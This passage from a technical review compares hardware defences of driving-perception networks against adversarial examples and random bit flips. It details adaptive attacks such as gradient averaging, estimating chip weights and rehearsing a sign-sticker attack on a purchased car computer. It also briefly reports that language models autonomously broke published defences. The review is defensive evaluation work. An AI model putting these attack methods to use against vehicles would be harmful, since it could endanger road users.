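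The original network was the easiest to attack. Retraining with noise reduced attack success rates somewhat, the digital accelerator reduced them further, and the analogue chip had the lowest rates for all three attacks. The model of the chip behaved much like the real one, which makes the team's other simulations more credible.

In this first comparison, the attacker had an easier task on the other four platforms, because each attack ran on the platform that had produced it. For the physical chip, the researchers prepared the images on the model and then transferred them, so some attacks may have failed because the model and the chip differ. Square and OnePixel avoid gradient masking in the strict sense, but both compare the network's scores from one query to the next, and noise can disturb that comparison too.

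### Noise at the output protects more

Lammie and colleagues ran the chip model with one source of noise at a time to find out which mattered. They added the noise to either the weights or the crossbar's output, and either drew it once or redrew it during operation. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each source until it reduced accuracy by 5%.

Output noise protected against attacks better than weight noise did. When the researchers mixed the two and kept the accuracy loss at about 5%, attacks succeeded steadily more often as the share of weight noise rose. They suspect that output noise works better because its strength does not depend on the input. The experiment cannot confirm this, because both kinds of weight noise depended on the input and neither kind of output noise did, so the location of the noise could matter just as much.

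Noise drawn once protected the network as well as noise that kept changing. This is surprising, because an attacker working on a chip with fixed errors faces an ordinary deterministic network. One possible explanation is that the simulation drew new fixed errors between preparing the attack and testing it, which would be like preparing the attack on one chip and testing it on another.

Stronger protection also meant lower accuracy. Weight noise that reduced accuracy by only 1% or 2.5% protected much less than the chip's full noise. Rounding and other predictable errors contributed almost nothing to the protection.

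### An attacker who owns the chip

For the hardest test, Lammie and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the chip. Programming noise makes the real weights differ from the intended ones, so an attacker using projected gradient descent (PGD) has to measure them.

In the two-by-two example, the attacker could apply 0.2 V to row 1 and nothing to row 2. Column 1 then carries 9.4 microamperes, which gives a conductance of 9.4 / 0.2 = 47 microsiemens instead of the intended 50. An output error of 0.4 microamperes would raise this estimate to 49 microsiemens. Averaging 100 readings would reduce a typical error of that size to about 0.04 microamperes, which changes the estimate by 0.2 microsiemens.

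The researchers did this for all weights at once. They sent 2,000 random inputs x through each crossbar, recorded the outputs y and looked for the weights that best explained them:

Ĝ = the matrix G that minimises Σ ‖G·x − y‖ over all 2,000 inputs

Each step of the attack then worked as follows:

1. Run the current image on the physical chip and record the inputs to every layer and the final output.
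2. Insert these values and the estimated weights Ĝ into a software copy of the network.
3. Compute the gradient in the copy, replacing steps that have no usable derivative with smooth ones.
4. Change the image and return to step 1.

The attack is slow because each step depends on the previous one, and the conductances drift while it runs. The researchers therefore limited it to 1,000 images. OnePixel needed only the chip's outputs.

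Attacks prepared on the chip succeeded more often than those prepared on the model, so the first comparison had overstated the protection. They still succeeded less often than attacks prepared and tested on the modelled digital accelerator. The chip was therefore still somewhat robust against an attacker who knew the hardware in detail.

It is unclear how much of the reported robustness would survive a stronger attack. The published attack computes the gradient at each step from a single pass, although the standard way to handle random noise is to average over many passes. The comparison also lacks an adversarially trained network. Lammie and colleagues regard adversarial training as requiring too much computation for practical use and concede that dedicated defences may protect better.

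They also argue that an attack tuned to one noisy chip is of little use against many others. This would matter on the road because a single sticker has to fool passing cars with different chips. But an attacker could optimise the sticker against many simulated chips at once, as attackers already do with viewing angles. The experiment changed small images digitally and did not test printed patches.

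Simulations with the chip model extended the result to a larger image classifier for 10,000 species of plants and animals and to a language model. The language model has about 125 million weights, roughly 30 times as many as the chip can hold.

### Lowering the supply voltage

Undervolting makes a digital chip noisy, but in the study by Majumdar and colleagues, the voltages that cause errors also frequently crashed the software on the FPGA board, because the board's processor shares a supply line with the accelerator. The researchers measured power at these voltages to get the energy figures, but they based the detection rates on simulated errors, which they created by flipping bits in the accelerator's 256 multiply-accumulate units and in a software model.

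Besides the detection method, which compares two runs, the study includes a correction method that simply uses the answer from an undervolted run:

| | Correction | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per image | One, at low voltage | One at normal and one at low voltage |
| Result on attacked images | 50% to 55% classified correctly | 77% (DenseNet) and 90% (VGG16) flagged |
| Time, relative to no defence | 1 | 2 |
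| Energy, relative to no defence | 0.67 to 0.72 | 1.67 to 1.72 |

Unlike most of the hardware defences, correction saves energy, but it leaves almost half of the attacks unresolved. Detection doubles the processing time, which could be acceptable in a car whose model takes only 15 milliseconds to run.

On ImageNet, raising the error rate from 0.02% to 2% increased the average detection rate for attacks from 81% to 97%. Without further training, a 2% error rate reduced accuracy on genuine images to almost zero. A short round of training with the errors present, using less than 0.6% of the original training images, restored it to about 80%. At lower error rates, accuracy stayed above 90%.

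Majumdar and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One trained the attack with random errors, and another used a second device with a different error pattern. At an error rate of 0.2%, the defence detected 88% of the first kind of attack and 81% of the second, and at 2% it detected all of both. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows the target device's error pattern. Because a chip's errors tend to recur, someone with access to the chip could probably learn its pattern.

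Controlling the error rate in a car would be difficult. On this board, the usable range was only about 12 millivolts wide, around 0.65 volts. The range differs from chip to chip and would probably shift with temperature and age.

### Light and spikes

Optical processors multiply and add with light. Tao and colleagues describe an earlier defence that adds an optical co-processor to a network as an extra layer. The device applies a fixed random transformation to the data. The attacker does not know the transformation's parameters, so cannot compute a gradient through it. The protection depends more on secrecy than on noise. An attacker with access to the device could presumably estimate the transformation from many inputs and outputs, as IBM's team did with its crossbars, or train a smooth substitute for it.

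*The Unlikely Hero*, a 2025 presentation by Lu, Yin and colleagues, applies the argument about crossbar errors to networks that run entirely on photonic hardware. The experiments in Klein's thesis instead use noise from random fluctuations of light to estimate how uncertain a network is about its answer. A car could use such an estimate to respond cautiously when the network is unsure of a sign, although an attacker may also be able to make a wrong answer look certain.

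Spiking processors pass brief pulses between artificial neurons instead of continuous values. A neuron sends a pulse only when its accumulated input crosses a threshold. Like rounding, this threshold can mask the gradient. Developers already replace it with a smooth curve to train spiking networks, and attackers can do the same. A claim that spiking makes a network robust therefore needs retesting with this replacement, preferably with several curves, since a poorly chosen one can also give a misleading gradient.

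Some of these processors have analogue circuits and also add ordinary noise. Klein modelled one of them, BrainScaleS-2, as an accelerator for matrix multiplication and found that its results can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. An attacker's software copy would have to reproduce this order to match the chip exactly, but a gradient attack can often succeed with an approximate copy.

### Accuracy, drift and temperature

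IBM's chip lost 4.11 points of accuracy compared with the original network, a loss that the attack success rate does not measure. In a car, this loss would affect nearly every frame, while the benefit would come only during an attack.

Accuracy also declines as the conductances drift. In IBM's simulation, it fell from 87.1% directly after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week. Drift grows roughly with the logarithm of time, so another sevenfold increase in time would lower accuracy by about three more points. If this trend continued, accuracy would be around 75% after a year without correction. Attacks became somewhat less successful over the same week, but this hardly justifies such a loss of accuracy in a car.

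Engineers can rewrite the memory from time to time or compensate for the drift. Joshi and colleagues help preserve accuracy by adjusting the network's normalisation values, which rescale each layer's output. Manufacturers have developed phase-change memory for vehicles. In *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells*, Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues (2021) measured cells from an automotive process by STMicroelectronics and looked for programming pulses that reduce noise, drift and differences between cells. They wanted accurate arithmetic, but success would remove some of the noise that is supposed to protect against attacks.

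Temperature is harder to plan for because analogue noise changes with it, and automotive chips often have to work from −40 °C to 105 °C or more. Klein found that training with noise was the most effective way to prepare a network for analogue hardware, but only if the noise in training matched the noise in use.

Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, address this mismatch by varying the strength of the noise during training. For every training image, the software first draws a noise level and then draws the noise itself:

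σ ~ N(α · σ₀, θ), then noise ~ N(0, σ)

Here N(m, s) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and σ₀ is the noise level the developer expects on the chip. The best settings were α = 0.45 and θ at roughly 0.4 times σ₀. For an expected level of 1.0, the software draws noise levels around 0.45 with a spread of about 0.4. The mean is lower than the expected level because varying the noise shifts the network's best performance towards noisier conditions.

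The paper's main results compare the network's performance over a wide range of noise levels with that of an ideal set of networks, each trained for exactly the level it encounters. On this measure, which is not accuracy, the scores were 97.3% on CIFAR-10, up from 72.3% with constant noise, and 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet, up from 38.5%. The benefit depends on how noisy the chip is expected to be. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 58.6% to 86.5% for an expected noise level of 0.5, but only from 37.9% to 43.2% for a level of 0.1.

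Wang and colleagues simulated the noise and did not test adversarial examples. Their method could help a car's network stay accurate as the chip warms up, but their results do not show that the network would resist attacks equally well at every temperature. Training with hardware errors may itself provide some protection. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, found that it significantly improved robustness even when the developer had only limited knowledge of the hardware's errors. IBM's retrained network was also harder to attack when run in ordinary 32-bit software, so part of this benefit is available without an analogue chip.

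The chip's natural protection would vary with its noise. If a change in temperature made the chip quieter, attacks would probably succeed more often, and if it made the chip noisier, the car would misread more genuine images. Lammie and colleagues expect this protection to shrink as engineers build more precise devices. They suggest that designers could then deliberately add noise at the output and accept a small loss of accuracy. A digital accelerator could add noise in the same way.

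## Independent tests with attackers who know the defence

Nearly all the robustness figures for these chips come from the teams that designed them. Software defences were also first tested by their designers, but outsiders have since checked many of them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two researchers evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Software defences have done poorly in these outside tests, though the samples were not random, since evaluators may prefer defences that look breakable.

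When a designer's attack fails, the result doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. The designer also has little reason to keep looking for a better attack. Finding one takes work, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but language models have begun to change that. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), language models attacked published defences unaided, and the two best results were 13% and 21% of the real defences broken. Those figures date from March 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

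### What a sound adaptive test includes

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how much the quality of the attack matters. The defence is software. It feeds noisy copies of an image at several resolutions into one network, then combines predictions from several layers with a rule called CrossMax. The evaluators first reproduced the designers' result and then strengthened the attack step by step, always with a bound of 8/255:

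| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the designers' test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus: prepare the attack on a copy that uses a simple average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus: average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus: more draws, more steps, another loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |

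The test used only 100 images, but a fall of 50 points is far too large to be chance. A sound test of a chip would follow much the same procedure:

1. Reproduce the designer's figure on the same model.
2. Find the part that hides the gradient, replace it with something smooth while preparing the attack, and then try the altered images on the real defence.
3. Average over random draws until further draws stop helping. For Zhang and colleagues, that was at about 100.
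4. Vary the number of steps, the starting point and the loss function.
5. Try the attack on a model that is certain to be vulnerable. The evaluators cite a method that retrains a network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The designers' original attack passed this check only 60% of the time.
6. Save the altered images and let a separate program check their size and measure accuracy on the real defence.

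The evaluators learned the last step when the defence's designer found a bug in their first version that allowed changes ten times larger than the bound. For a detector, the tester also has to set the false-positive rate in advance and count an attack as successful only if it causes an error without triggering the detector.

### What averaging achieves

Averaging over n queries divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √n, so 100 queries cut it tenfold. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it doesn't need a precise value. Suppose the true gradient at one pixel is 0.2 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1:

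| Queries averaged | Remaining noise | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 98% |

With one query, the attacker is doing little better than tossing a coin. With 100, nearly every pixel moves in the right direction.

The calculation assumes that the noise changes with every query. Fixed errors in a chip, such as misprogrammed conductances, do not average out. This helps an attacker who wants to fool that particular chip. An attacker who wants to fool other chips of the same type has to average over several chips, and averaging over ten reduces the chip-specific errors only by a factor of about three.

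An attacker can defeat a random defence by averaging over its random draws if every version of the network shares a weakness that the noise only hides. Randomness still helps if different versions have different weaknesses. For example, a chip might pick version A or version B of a network with equal probability. If one change to the image fools only A, another fools only B, and no permitted change fools both, the best attack works half the time, whereas it would always work if the chip always used A. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives the conditions under which choosing randomly between models helps in this way.

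Averaging can also make a defence look better than it is. In the example, suppose A fails when the image moves in one direction and B fails when it moves in the opposite direction. The two gradients cancel, the averaged attack stays where it started, and the tester records 100% accuracy instead of the true 50%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proves for linear classifiers that averaged PGD can miss adversarial examples in this way. The paper's own attack takes the models one at a time, adding a change aimed at the current model and keeping it only if the average accuracy does not rise.

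They tried this on pairs of neural networks whose designers had reported a gain of about 15 points over a single adversarially trained network. Averaged PGD also showed a large gain, but under the new attack the pairs were less robust than the single network in all five architectures shown.

Fu and colleagues' adaptive test of the 2-in-1 Accelerator, which left a gain of 9 points on CIFAR-10, also relied on averaging, so an attack that took the precisions one at a time might reduce that gain further. But the network's versions at different precisions share the same weights, so they are probably more alike than two separately trained networks, and their gradients may cancel less. Dbouk and Shanbhag did not test the chip's method.

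### Two arithmetic defences re-tested by a rival

Before presenting DNNShield, Samavatian and colleagues rebuilt two earlier defences for VGG16 and ResNet50: the inexact multipliers of Defensive Approximation and the random precision of the 2-in-1 Accelerator. They tested these with CW and EAD, attacks that let the attacker choose how confident the network should be in its wrong answer. They measured confidence as the number of standard deviations by which the highest class score exceeds the average. In their example, an attack with a confidence of 12 is still invisible to the naked eye.

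Both defences coped fairly well with attacks of low and medium confidence, but as confidence rose, their accuracy on attacked images fell below 20%. Samavatian and colleagues also used the defences as detectors, flagging an image whenever the protected and unprotected networks disagreed. This worked better, but above a confidence of 8 it caught fewer than half of the attacks. Across all 14 attack variants, one inexact multiplier detected an average of 36% of attacks on VGG16 and flagged 29% of genuine images. On ResNet50, it detected 15% of attacks and flagged 19% of genuine images.

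Samavatian and colleagues are rivals with an interest in such results, and the details of their tests leave room for doubt. They replaced the original 32-bit multiplier of Defensive Approximation with seven 8-bit ones from a public library to try a wider range of errors. Those multipliers may protect less or more than the original.

The attacks on random precision were also much stronger than its designers had planned for. In the high-confidence CW attacks that Samavatian and colleagues list, the most heavily altered colour value moved by 20% to 25% of the full range. Fu and colleagues' standard bound is about 3%, and they measured a gain of 13.6 points from random precision against a version of CW held to that bound. Both results can be true, and the re-test mainly shows that the protection doesn't extend to larger changes.

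The attackers in the re-test used little of what they could have known about the defence. They prepared their images for a fixed precision of 4 or 16 bits instead of averaging over the whole range, and choosing a more confident attack was enough to succeed. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), which is independent of DNNShield and itself proposes random groups of networks as a defence, also reports that these groups become less effective as the attack's confidence grows.

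Samavatian and colleagues consider it a weakness of Defensive Approximation that the multiplier's errors depend on the input. Guesmi and colleagues, who designed the defence, count this as an advantage over low-precision networks, which an attacker can reverse engineer. Samavatian and colleagues have the better argument, since an attacker can reproduce errors that depend only on the input.

DNNShield needs the same scrutiny, because its designers' averaging attacks did not converge. Zhang and colleagues had the same trouble attacking their target directly, and succeeded only after preparing the attack on a smoother copy. A tester could try this with a copy of DNNShield that reduces weights gradually instead of removing them abruptly.

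### When approximation makes an attack easier

In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) tested approximation as a defence without promoting a defence of their own. They put eight approximate 8-bit multipliers into LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and ran ten attacks prepared on the exact network. The test was easier for the defence than an adaptive one because the attacker did not know about the approximation.

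Their best-known result comes from an attack that reduces the contrast of the image. At one strength, it reduced the exact network's accuracy by 0.06% and an approximate network's by 53%. That approximate network correctly classified 93% of unaltered digits, 97% of digits with moderately reduced contrast and 45% of those with strongly reduced contrast. The 53-point drop appears to be measured from the exact network's 98%, so about five of those points reflect the approximate network's lower accuracy before any attack. The other seven approximate networks lost at most three points to the same attack.

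One bad multiplier out of eight disproves a universal claim. The network with that multiplier also lost 23 points under PGD with a small bound of 0.05, while the exact network lost one. The contrast result may be more worrying for a car, since fog and glare can reduce contrast without an attacker.

Siddique and Hoque found that AlexNet on CIFAR-10 was about equally robust to gradient-based attacks with approximate and exact multipliers. Guesmi and colleagues had found strong protection with the same network and dataset, but their approximate multiplier had an average error of 33%. Siddique and Hoque excluded multipliers that reduced ordinary accuracy too much, and those they kept made much smaller errors. Neither they nor Samavatian and colleagues tested the circuit that Guesmi and colleagues used.

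### Recent software defences

The newest comparison of random defences also covers only software. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, assume an attacker who sees the network's scores but not its weights. Their test shows how quickly protection shrinks when the attacker repeats each query and averages the answers. The figures are attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

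| Where the defence adds randomness | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Output scores | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Internal activations | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Random scaling of the scores (their own proposal) | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

The first three defences lose much of their effect when the attacker makes only ten queries per step. The third is the closest to a noisy analogue chip, although such a chip adds noise in every layer. Dashtbani and colleagues also attacked a non-random defence that distorts the scores to lead attackers in the wrong direction. Reversing direction after ten failed attempts raised the attacker's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but also raised the average number of queries from 115 to about 2,900.

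The paper's own proposal performs best, as one would expect. It multiplies all the scores by one random factor. Averaging is a slow way to remove that factor, since an attacker who receives the scaled scores can remove it after a single query by dividing them by their overall size. That attack would probably be a much stronger test than the one in the table.

### Few queries and no access to the chip

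Defenders of these designs can reply that such attackers are unrealistic. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign cannot send thousands of images to a passing car, read its scores or measure its chip. Dashtbani and colleagues add that averaging takes the attacker more work and makes the attempt easier to notice.

A transferred attack is prepared on another network and needs no queries to the car. Samavatian and colleagues note that EAD transfers particularly well and therefore threatens defences that rely on poor transfer, in which they include random precision. By the designers' own figures, 12% to 38% of attacks prepared on an exact AlexNet still fooled the inexact one. If each of 20 different stickers independently had a 12% chance of working, there would be a 92% chance that at least one worked, though the attacker would still have to find out which.

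If a manufacturer adopted one of these chips, an attacker could solve that problem by buying the car, or just its driving computer, and showing it images in a garage, where nobody would be monitoring the queries. At 30 frames a second, 100 repetitions take a little over three seconds. The 10,000 queries that Dashtbani and colleagues allow take less than six minutes, and an attack with 400 steps and 100 repetitions at each step takes about 22 minutes.

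Several things could slow rehearsal. The owner may see only the recognised speed limit on the dashboard, not the scores. Attacks that use only labels typically need thousands of queries instead of dozens, and tracking software would slow each query. A printed sticker also has to work at many distances and angles, which requires many more trials. Even if these together made the attack a hundred times slower, 22 minutes would become about a day and a half. This is a calculation, not a demonstration on a car, but it suggests that relying on attackers to run short of queries is weak protection.

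Lammie and colleagues attacked IBM's analogue chip directly and found that access to the hardware helps attackers, though some protection remained. Differences between chips are a better argument for the defence than limited access, because an attacker who practises on one car doesn't learn another car's fixed errors.

Fresh randomness in every frame can also help if the car's tracking software takes a majority vote. Suppose a sticker fools a random chip in 40% of frames and the draws are independent. Over 60 frames, the majority would be wrong about 4% of the time. If the sticker works in 60% of frames, the majority would be wrong about 93% of the time. A moderate gain in robustness could therefore matter a lot on the road, but only if it brings the share of frames the sticker fools below half.

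### Which designs outsiders have tested

| Design | Attack test by another team | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive Approximation | Samavatian and colleagues; Siddique and Hoque | Neither used the original multiplier |
| 2-in-1 Accelerator | Samavatian and colleagues | Rival designers; no averaging over precisions |

No independent attack test of Ptolemy was found. None was found for DNNGuard, sDNNGuard, GERALT, DeepFense, DNNShield, Themis, DetectX or IBM's chip either, but this is less certain because a paper on another design may include such a test. Gan and colleagues compared Ptolemy with DeepFense, but they took at least some of DeepFense's accuracy figures from the DeepFense paper.

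The important test for DNNGuard is whether attackers can evade the detection network that runs on it. Samavatian and colleagues point out that DNNGuard's designers did not evaluate a specific detection network, and they believe adaptive attackers can evade separate detection networks as a class. A carmaker would therefore have to choose a detector first, then have outsiders attack it together with the network it protects.

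## Fault-injection experiments on random hardware errors

Random hardware errors, such as bits flipped by cosmic-ray neutrons, are too rare to study by waiting for them. At sea level, only about 13 neutrons an hour pass through each square centimetre, according to lecture slides by Rech, and most do no harm. Researchers therefore introduce hardware errors on purpose to see how a system responds, a method called fault injection.

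### Three ways to introduce an error

The quickest way to inject faults is in software. In *BRAUM*, Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (2022) pause a running program, flip one random bit in a register (a small store for numbers the processor is using) and let the program continue. Other tools flip a bit in a layer's output. Researchers can run thousands of such trials, but they have to assume what form a fault takes. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) cites beam tests in which a fault in a graphics processor's scheduling circuit produced huge or invalid values, a case that flipping one bit in one number does not cover.

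A more faithful method simulates the processor's circuits cycle by cycle and flips bits in the simulation. This shows how an error spreads through the hardware, but it requires a detailed description of the chip and is very slow. According to *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models*, getting statistically meaningful results can take years. Vision transformers are networks that compare every part of an image with every other part.

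The third method exposes a real chip to a particle beam. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) aimed neutrons at a small Google accelerator chip. A computer outside the beam controlled the chip and compared every result with the correct one. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, so one minute was equivalent to 1,844 years of natural exposure. The paper equates the 266-hour campaign to 258 billion years, but its own figures give 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.

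Beam tests produce realistic errors but rarely show where they started. This accelerator does not expose the results of individual layers during a run. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a beam test of an FPGA, notes that brief pulses in the logic are hard to isolate because they end up looking like corrupted memory. Beams also don't reproduce manufacturing defects or years of wear. Some teams combine beam tests with software fault injection. Coelho and colleagues ran parts of a network in the beam, recorded the wrong outputs and inserted them into the full network in software.

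### One number, two flips

Suppose an activation a has the value 2, and the chip stores it in a 16-bit format with two bits after the binary point. The lowest bit is then worth 0.25, and one of the higher bits is worth 1,024. The network uses a to compute two scores:

stop = 5 + 0.1a

yield = 1 + 0.4a

| Value of a | Stop | Yield | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 5.2 | 1.8 | Stop |
| 2.25 (lowest bit flipped) | 5.225 | 1.9 | Stop |
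| 1,026 (bit worth 1,024 flipped) | 107.6 | 411.4 | Yield |
| 10 (same error, cut back to a limit of 10) | 6 | 5 | Stop |

Floating-point numbers are even more sensitive, because some of their bits store an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point number turns 0.5 into 32,768. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that flips in this bit caused most of the accuracy loss in a small vision transformer, while flips in other bits had little effect. Fewer than six random flips among roughly 180 million stored bits sharply reduced average accuracy.

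One remedy is to overwrite the two lowest bits of each weight with copies of its highest exponent bit, then take a majority vote of the three bits before using the weight. This needs no extra memory, whereas standard error-correcting memory that protects 64 bits at a time needs 12.5% more. It also kept the networks working at higher error rates. The 8-bit integers common in cars have no exponent, so a single bit flip changes a weight by at most 128 steps, though a flip in the accelerator's wider running total can cause a far larger change.

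### Ranger clips values that are out of range

The last row of the table shows range restriction. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, describe a software version called Ranger, which works as follows:

1. Before the model goes into use, the developer runs about 20% of the training images through it. The software records the smallest and largest output of each activation function, the step that follows a layer's weighted sums.
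2. The software adds these limits to the model after each activation function. It also applies them to certain operations that follow, such as pooling, which combines neighbouring values and cannot exceed the same limits unless something has gone wrong.
3. In operation, the model replaces any value above the upper limit with the upper limit, and any value below the lower limit with the lower limit.

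The second step matters because an error can arise between two activation functions. In an example from the paper, a fault during pooling turns 2 into 1,026. If the next limit is 1,000, the error passes through almost unchanged, but a limit of 10 on the pooling step reduces the value to 10. The clipped value is still wrong, though usually close enough for the network to give the right answer. Replacing out-of-range values with zero worked worse, with VGG16 misclassifying three of five test images.

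Chen and colleagues tested eight networks on ten inputs each, with thousands of injected faults. Two of the networks compute a steering angle directly from a camera image. In one case, a single fault changed the angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°. The table shows how often a fault caused a large steering error, averaged over thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees:

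| Steering model | Unprotected | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave, original | 20.42% | 7.35% |
| Nvidia Dave, retrained, with tighter limits | 22.54% | 2.9% |

The original Dave model computes its angle in radians through a function that magnifies small errors, so Chen and colleagues trained a version that outputs degrees. The paper's main average for steering, which falls from 23.76% to 2.49%, appears to include this retrained version. With the original Dave model instead, the average would fall from 22.70% to 3.92%.

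Normal limits did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs in any of the eight networks. Tighter limits, which covered 99.9% of the recorded values, reduced the share of faults that caused steering errors above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. But they also raised the root-mean-square error on ordinary frames from 6.1 to 8.6 degrees, which is a large loss of accuracy for protection against a rare event.

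Ranger increases the number of arithmetic operations by an average of 0.53%. It increased the measured running time on graphics processors by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 54 milliseconds that the Honda computer has to spare on average. The experimenters assumed that memory and control circuits worked correctly and did not test faults in the last layer, where clipping does not help. When two to five bits flipped at once, Ranger reduced large steering errors from 58.38% to 6.97% of runs.

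### Transformers need more clipping

Ranger's limits work less well on transformers, which newer object detectors often use. Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Global Clipper* that a transformer's attention blocks contain large linear layers with no ordinary activation function to clip. An error there can spread across the whole image and make the detector report objects that do not exist. Their method adds limits to these layers and sets out-of-range values to zero.

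The experiments included about 3.3 million tests on two transformer detectors and two older convolutional ones, some of them using road images. Without protection, up to about 6% of bit flips changed what the transformers detected. The new limits reduced this to nearly zero for flips in activations and below about 3% for flips in weights. The tests flipped only the nine highest of 32 bits, so a flip at a random position would do less harm on average. The unprotected transformers were generally more tolerant of flips than the convolutional networks.

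The neutron tests by Coelho and colleagues also suggest that most errors inside a transformer are harmless. The main transformer layers produced the most errors, but these rarely changed the predicted class. Errors in the first step, which converts patches of the image into numbers, changed the class in about 15% of cases in a smaller model and 20% in a larger one. This step needs very little computation, so a designer could duplicate it with little overhead. However, the networks classified small images, so a detector for street scenes might have other weak points.

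### Driving software absorbs many perception errors

A wrong detection matters only if it affects how the car moves. To follow errors that far, Gan and colleagues injected 14,196 of them into Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated car. They imitated bit flips, attacks and software bugs, and measured the error propagation rate, which is the share of injected errors that corrupt the commands to the steering, throttle and brakes:

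| Part of Autoware | Error propagation rate |
|---|---|
| Camera and lidar detection and tracking | 0% |
| Localisation by matching lidar data to a map | 23.4% |
| Path following | 17.8% |
| Smoothing of commands | 69.2% |
| Final selection of commands | 80.6% |
| Decision-making | 100% |

Perception errors disappeared because the software combines sensors twice. First, it compares objects detected by the camera with objects detected by the lidar. If a faulty camera box has no match, the software discards it and keeps the lidar box. It then adds the raw lidar points to the obstacle map, so an object can still appear there if both detectors missed it. Errors that arise near the end of the processing chain have few later steps to correct them. Localisation is an exception to this pattern because it comes earlier than path following but was more fragile.

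Gan and colleagues counted an output as corrupted only if it fell far outside its normal range, which excluded smaller changes to the path. If they spread the errors evenly across the programs, each program received about 600, and a true failure rate of up to 0.5% could still have produced no failures.

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) report a similar order for a newer system. They connected a real Jetson computer to a driving simulator and injected one, three or five bit flips at a time. Faults in perception reduced the share of successful drives the least, followed by faults in planning and then control. This result does not independently confirm the vulnerability-adaptive protection study described next, because they built the test platform with members of that study's team.

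### Spending protection where errors do most harm

Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, used this pattern to design a method called vulnerability-adaptive protection. They model bit flips that occur in a single clock cycle in a general-purpose or graphics processor, and assume that error-correcting codes protect memory and caches. For perception and localisation, software compares each output with recent ones and repeats the calculation if the output looks abnormal. For planning and control, a second processor core runs the same programs, and the system stores the messages between programs so that it can repeat a faulty step.

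The researchers compared this method in Autoware with protection applied uniformly to the whole system:

| Protection | Latency | Extra computing energy | Error propagation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | – | 46.5% |
| Check all outputs for abnormal values | 245 ms | 33% | 24.2% |
| Run everything twice on the same hardware | 347 ms | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three complete computers | 164 ms | 170% | 0% |
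| Two computers with regular saved states | 610 ms | 92% | 0% |
| Vulnerability-adaptive protection | 173 ms | 4% | 0% |

Checking all outputs works poorly because planning and control outputs sometimes have to change suddenly. If the car brakes hard for a good reason, the checker may flag the new command as an error and replace it. In the program that selects the final commands, 97.3% of protection failures were false alarms of this kind. Perception outputs trigger few such false alarms, so the low-overhead method suits perception better.

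Perception and localisation take 127 of the 164 milliseconds in the unprotected system, or 77%. When carmakers duplicate the whole computer, as some do, most of the extra hardware therefore repeats the work that tolerates random errors best. Protecting the lightweight programs at the end of the chain adds far less overhead and prevents more corrupted commands.

However, the error propagation rate describes only what happens after a fault, and perception probably suffers more faults than control because it keeps more hardware busy for longer. In Autoware, perception runs for 58 milliseconds per cycle and control for two. On equal hardware, faults would hit perception 29 times as often, so a propagation rate of about 2.8% in perception would corrupt as many commands as a rate of 80% in control. Gan and colleagues' results make a rate that high in perception unlikely for the errors they tested.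 The case for selective protection is therefore fairly strong for brief errors in a car with lidar. Wan and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest it can satisfy the strictest automotive safety level, because a limited test without failures cannot show that the failure rate is as low as safety rules require.

### Permanent faults and cars without lidar

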